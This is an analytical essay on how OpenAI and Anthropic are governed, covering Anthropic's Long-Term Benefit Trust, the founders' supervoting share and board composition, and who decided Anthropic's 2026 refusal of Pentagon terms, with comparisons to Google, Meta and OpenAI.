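Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, seven months after the Pentagon contract, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting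 observer.

No published minutes or statements show that the company's board, the Foundation or the committee reviewed that contract. The directors may have approved it in a telephone call that was never made public, since companies have to disclose very little about such things, as Aprill noted. But OpenAI spent the following weekend defending the deal against a boycott and charges of haste, and it would have had good reason to say so if its directors had examined the terms closely.

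The Foundation's powers could also change under financial pressure. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure prevented OpenAI from selling shares at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement. This is a prediction, but investors' demands already led OpenAI to restructure once, and the company has since filed for a share sale.

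### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect four of the company's seven directors, through a special share that pays nothing. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. They also advise its leaders on major decisions.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, described how it worked when it began in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company chose the first trustees, who would choose their successors after consulting its directors and chief executive. Trustees served renewable one-year terms. They received advance notice of certain important board actions and could ask for any information they reasonably needed for their work.

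Despite the trustees' right to information, Anthropic could withhold material from them to protect customers' confidentiality. This exception could matter a good deal for military work, because the Pentagon requires a lot of secrecy and trustees would find it hard to advise on a contract they couldn't read.

Anthropic had four trustees when it filed to sell shares in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
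- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank on defence and foreign policy, and once advised Senator John McCain.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist and a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on defence.

Two of the four trustees therefore have close professional ties to national security. The trust's purpose does not require it to oppose military work, and these trustees should not be assumed to oppose it. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

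Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he had been lenient as a trustee in the hope of getting the job, but trustees are less independent if they can expect to work for the people they oversee. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

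### A majority that came late

The trust did not have a majority on the board when Anthropic refused the Pentagon. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the trust's right to elect four directors to February 2026. But the business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that trust-appointed directors became a majority only when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board on 14 April, almost seven weeks after the refusal. Until then, the trust had chosen at most three of six directors.

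The trust soon lost its majority. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), pointed out that the company's certificate at the time let the chief executive break a tie. As long as the trust left its fourth seat empty, Amodei would have won a vote that split evenly between its directors and the rest.

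Even with a full set of four directors, the trustees could not decide a contract themselves, because the directors they choose must use their own judgment. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust as able to block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The post by loops suggests how this might work. Anthropic must warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and the trust can then try to prevent them through its directors. An ordinary sale to a customer is probably not one of those steps.

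Shareholders could also override the trust. In its 2023 form, a large enough majority could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this a failsafe that protected investors, and said the required majority would grow over time. Fortune called it a "kill switch". Investors could in theory have used it in March 2026 to punish the trust's directors for supporting the refusal, if those directors did support it. There is no sign that anyone tried, and the investors who spoke publicly were too divided to make it likely.

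### The founders' share

Anthropic's October 2026 filing added a second source of control, held by its seven co-founders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had never had extra voting power before, which means they had none in February. Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

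| Class of share | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them |
| F (a single share) | A company formed by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
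| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |

The founders own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, based on the holdings from the filing reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Their special share still gives them a majority of the general vote, which issuing new stock can't dilute. They can keep this control even if they give away nearly all their other shares, which matters because each has pledged to give away 80%.

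A majority of the founders must agree on how to use the special share. If they can't, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so dissatisfied shareholders would need several annual meetings to replace the directors they elect. The trust would keep its four seats.

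For now, the founders' share elects three directors and the trust elects four. For one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The committee can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the committee. Most listed companies must keep executives off their nominating committees, but KSL explains that the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from that rule.

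The founders and employees together can stop the trust from freely choosing who fills the seventh seat, which gives it a majority on the board. This is what Mowshowitz means when he says they can overrule the trust. Anthropic's staff now have a vote on that one seat, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to destroy the company to get their way over its board in 2023.

Suppose that in 2027 Amodei and most public shareholders disagree about whether to accept another Pentagon demand. Whichever side he takes, the shareholders can't elect a director or pass a resolution over the founders' objection. Only the board could overrule him, and the trust's directors would need all four of their votes to do so without help. The new terms therefore protect the founders' decisions from investors but do much less to stop the founders from abandoning Anthropic's red lines.

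The founders' share may also protect the trust. If its votes count towards the majority needed to override the trustees, outside investors can no longer reach that majority alone. But the founders could then join investors to weaken the trust, so its survival would depend partly on the people it is supposed to oversee.

Some of Anthropic's largest shareholders have influence that does not depend on votes. After the share sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, before a small dilution, and both also supply it with computing. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. There is no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to change a policy. If one did, the founders' 50.1% would not help, because the supplier would not need a shareholder vote.

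### Founder control at Google and Meta

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half the votes at its parent, Alphabet, so nobody could have outvoted them if they had wanted to keep the 2018 weapons pledge. There is no public sign that either founder tried to stop management from dropping the pledge or signing the classified contract. They may have agreed with both decisions or left them to Sundar Pichai.

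Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has about 61% of the company's votes. He needed nobody's permission to open Llama to the military in November 2024, and he could have kept Meta's ban on military use indefinitely. Six months later, Meta announced that it would build headsets for soldiers with Anduril. Elon Musk also had firm control of xAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms before OpenAI did.

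Founder control is also too common to distinguish Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, usually so that founders could keep most of the votes. These shares let founders protect whatever they want. The founders of Google and Meta either did not want a restriction on military work or did not value one enough to defend it.

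### Who decided to refuse

All the public evidence suggests that Dario Amodei made the decision to refuse. He handled the negotiations and announced the refusal under his own name. The board may have discussed the matter, and directors probably knew about the threat to billions of dollars of revenue. But no public document records a vote, advice from the trust, or an attempt by a director to change his mind.

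The table sets this decision beside others in which somebody might have overruled management.

| Decision | Who might have overruled management | What is known of their part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its military ban, January 2024 | The nonprofit's board | No public record of a review |
| Google drops its weapons pledge, February 2025 | Page and Brin | No public sign that they objected |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, February 2026 | The board | Its approval was required, after consulting the trust |
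| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon, February 2026 | The board, with at most half its members chosen by the trust | No public record of a vote |
| OpenAI signs with the Pentagon, February 2026 | The OpenAI Foundation, and perhaps its safety committee | No public record of a review |

Anthropic's promise to pause training is the most revealing comparison. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for handling dangerous capabilities, had committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer promised to pause alone.

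Anthropic's reason was that a pause would achieve little if its competitors carried on. Mowshowitz reads its October filing as taking the same position. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company even if its competitors did not, but it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

On Tuesday Anthropic accepted the argument that rivals would go ahead even if it held back. It rejected the same argument on Thursday, even though competitors were as ready to supply the Pentagon as they were to keep training models. The same executives, directors and trustees were in place for both decisions, so the governance structure can't by itself explain why Anthropic kept one commitment and dropped the other.

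If anything, the board and the trust had a clearer role in the commitment that Anthropic dropped. Earlier versions of the scaling policy required the board to approve any change after consulting the trust, while no comparable rule is known for military contracts. The board's formal right of approval did not preserve the commitment, though the overseers may have had good reasons to drop it, since a pause that only helps a less careful rival could make things worse.

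Financial risk explains part of the difference. Pausing could have put Anthropic's whole business at risk by letting its rivals get ahead, while the Pentagon contract was a tiny part of that business. Because of the government's threats, the refusal could have cost Anthropic far more than the contract was worth, but it did not carry the same risk of leaving the company with an obsolete model.

### Conviction and the freedom to act on it

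The simplest explanation for the refusal is that Anthropic's founders believed in the two restrictions. In an essay published a month earlier, Amodei had argued that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. The essay is imperfect evidence, because his company was already arguing with the Pentagon when he published it. But his position fits his decision to allow foreign intelligence work and offensive cyber operations, which an executive who only wanted to look principled might also have refused.

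Conviction also explains why people with similar powers made different decisions at other companies. Zuckerberg had much more formal control over Meta in 2024 than Amodei had over Anthropic in February 2026, and he used it to open Meta's policy to military use. OpenAI's nonprofit had a mission close to Anthropic's and could replace every director, yet the company signed.

Defenders of Anthropic's structure can reply that an executive's convictions matter little if others can overrule him. According to Alex Turner, Demis Hassabis failed to get the semi-independent board he wanted for DeepMind. Hassabis now defends DeepMind's work for the Pentagon, so he may have changed his mind, but as head of a Google subsidiary he could not have refused the contract on his own authority. Amodei ran a separate company, and no single investor could dismiss him.

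This reply is persuasive about independence in general but much less so about Anthropic's more unusual arrangements. In February 2026 the founders' share did not exist, and the trust's directors were not a majority of the board. Amodei ran a private company whose investors mostly wanted to stay invested, and its public-benefit status made a lawsuit unlikely to succeed. Many founders of fast-growing companies have nearly as much freedom.

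The arrangements may matter more from now on, because a listed company attracts shareholders who never agreed to its mission and may lose patience with a principle that costs them money. The founders can ignore those shareholders, but they could also use that freedom to give up a restriction. If Amodei decides that Claude has become reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, public shareholders won't be able to stop him, and the trust will need four directors who disagree with him to do so.
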